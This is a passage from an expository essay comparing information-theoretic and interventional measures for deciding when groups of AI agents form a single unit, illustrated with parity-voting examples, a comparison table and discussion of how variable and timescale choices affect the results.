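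A search that starts with ABC and adds one agent at a time would stop there, because neither D nor E alone improves the prediction, but a search that tries adding both would continue to the whole team. The whole team also scores higher when information is divided by group size, because the two trios share a member. Two trios with no shared member would tie with their union at 0.18 per member, whereas the overlapping trios carry the same information with only five agents. A penalty for size could therefore merge two overlapping groups into one.

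### Integrated patterns

Biehl and colleagues object that Krakauer and colleagues' method assigns an individual the same fixed set of variables in every possible history. But a bacterium replaces its molecules and moves, and could have moved elsewhere in another history. A collective of AI agents could similarly replace its members, or recruit different ones if the task went differently.

Their alternative starts with a pattern, meaning particular values of particular variables at particular times. For any way $\pi$ of dividing a pattern $x_O$ into parts $x_b$, they calculate

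$$\text{mi}_\pi(x_O)=\log_2\frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}.$$

For a given division of a pattern into parts, the measure is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A pattern counts as an entity only if the measure is positive for every possible division. The idea is that the two halves of a soap bubble belong together in a way that half a bubble and a nearby rock do not.

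In the five-agent example, where both trios output an even number of ones every round, the outputs of ABC pass this test, with a lowest value of 1 bit. The outputs of CDE, the unplanned group ABDE and the whole team also pass, so C belongs to three entities at once. ABC with D added fails because separating D from the trio gives zero. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (2017), which develops the theory further, also reports overlapping entities in its small example systems.

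Copies pass the test as easily as parity groups do, so it is not a test for synergy. It also takes a lot of computation, because a pattern that covers ten agents in a single round has 115,974 possible divisions, and the number is far larger for a pattern that covers several rounds. Biehl and colleagues present these patterns as a foundation for a theory of agents. They would apply the same test to rocks and crystals, and only afterwards ask which entities perceive, act and have goals.

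### Only one unit at a time

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 to explain consciousness, gives a different answer about overlap. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much dividing a system at its weakest point changes its cause-and-effect structure. Calculating Φ requires knowing how each part would respond to interventions, so a record of outputs is not enough.

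Many synergistic groups would have a Φ of zero. The strangers do not affect one another, so dividing them changes nothing. If agent C computes the parity of A and B but never influences them, Φ is also zero, because influence has to run in both directions across every division.

Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is a unit. If {A, B, C} had more Φ than {C, D, E} and more than the whole team, C would belong only to {A, B, C}. D and E could still form a unit. Two symmetrical trios would tie, and the theory would need another rule to choose between them.

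The postulate makes some sense for consciousness, where it expresses the idea that each experience has definite limits. It is harder to justify for groups that act. In the earlier example, Maria sits on both the hiring committee and the budget committee, and both can still make decisions and pursue aims. Researchers can borrow the theory's emphasis on intervention without adopting exclusion. Berg and colleagues were inspired by the theory but don't claim to measure Φ, and their groups are disjoint only because of how they cut the graph.

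### Telling copies from a team

Doubrovinski (2026) argues in *Individuality from information and intervention* that identifying individuals requires both information and intervention. The paper uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Two exact copies of an object contain the same information, so measuring their contents cannot distinguish one individual from two. But changing one copy alters that copy's future and need not alter the other's.

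Doubrovinski turns this into a test. An experimenter replaces the contents of one region and later examines another. The first region transmits to the second if, for at least three-quarters of all possible replacements, the experimenter can work out the replacement almost exactly from the second region's later contents. The regions are separated if the experimenter can learn almost nothing about the replacement from those contents. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals, because the systems would have responded differently to a change.

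The same issue arises with AI agents, because developers can run many copies of one model. Two other groups of three can be compared with the strangers. The first consists of clones, which are copies of a model that receive the same instruction and have no contact with each other. The second is a team that follows a common plan, and if one member fails, the others take over its work. The instruction and the plan, like the secret, change in one round out of ten. All scores are in bits, and the pattern score is the lowest value for two consecutive rounds in which nothing has changed.

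| | Strangers | Clones | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical emergence score | +0.53 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Organismal individuality | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Integrated pattern score | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| What the others do if one member fails | Nothing | Nothing | Take over its work |

The emergence score distinguishes only the strangers, who have the least claim to be a unit. Organismal individuality and the pattern score are the same for all three groups. As long as no member fails, we could not tell the clones from the team even with a perfect record of their outputs.

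Doubrovinski's automata are deterministic, but AI agents' responses are partly random, so an intervention on them would need many repetitions. A joint response is also not enough to show a shared goal. If a driver brakes on a busy road, the cars behind brake too, but the resulting traffic jam has no goal. To test for a shared goal, an experimenter could block the team's usual method and see whether its members reach the same result another way. A group that only follows a chain of reactions should have no particular tendency to do so.

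### Different variables, different units

All these answers depend on what the researcher counts as a part. Riedl and Rosas point out that in a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Separate agents seem a more natural choice, but there is still more than one way to describe them in a log.

Suppose agent C outputs the parity of A's and B's votes. If the log records each vote, A and B have 1 bit of synergy about C. If it instead records A's vote and whether B disagreed with A, the second entry alone determines C, so the synergy is zero. Both logs contain the same information, and either is a reasonable choice, since meeting minutes could naturally say "B dissented".

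Whether agents appear to have a group rule also depends on which states can occur. In Pérez-Reche's example, exactly two of three magnets always point up. The product of their states is then the same in every allowed arrangement, so a three-way interaction that depends on the product makes no difference. Similarly, if exactly two of three agents always vote yes, a rule based on the parity of their votes always gives the same result. The same agents could therefore appear to have a group rule in one task and none in another.

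Choosing the boundary adds further possibilities. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts $2^n-2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a system and an environment. For ten agents that is 1,022 ways, and there are more if the variables also include their tools, their shared files or the people who instruct them.

The choice of timescale has a similar effect. The strangers' parity on one day provides 0.53 bits about their parity the next day, but only 0.08 bits about it five days later and less than 0.01 bits after ten days. They would look like a self-predicting individual at one timescale and like noise at another. Conversely, comparing consecutive days could miss the plan of a team that acts once a week. Krakauer and colleagues warn that very short or very long timescales may hide the regularities they look for. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting results for at least one alternative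 time lag. Integrated information theory instead extends the exclusion postulate to timescales, so only the timescale with the highest Φ counts.

Doubrovinski varies the threshold for how much a region's contents may change from one step to the next, and records which individuals appear, split or merge across the whole range. In one automaton based on a parity rule, a square pattern splits into four separate individuals, and the split persists over a wide range of thresholds. An inspector could similarly vary the time lags and the ways of recording outputs. A group of agents that persists across many reasonable settings is more plausibly a unit than one that appears at a single setting.
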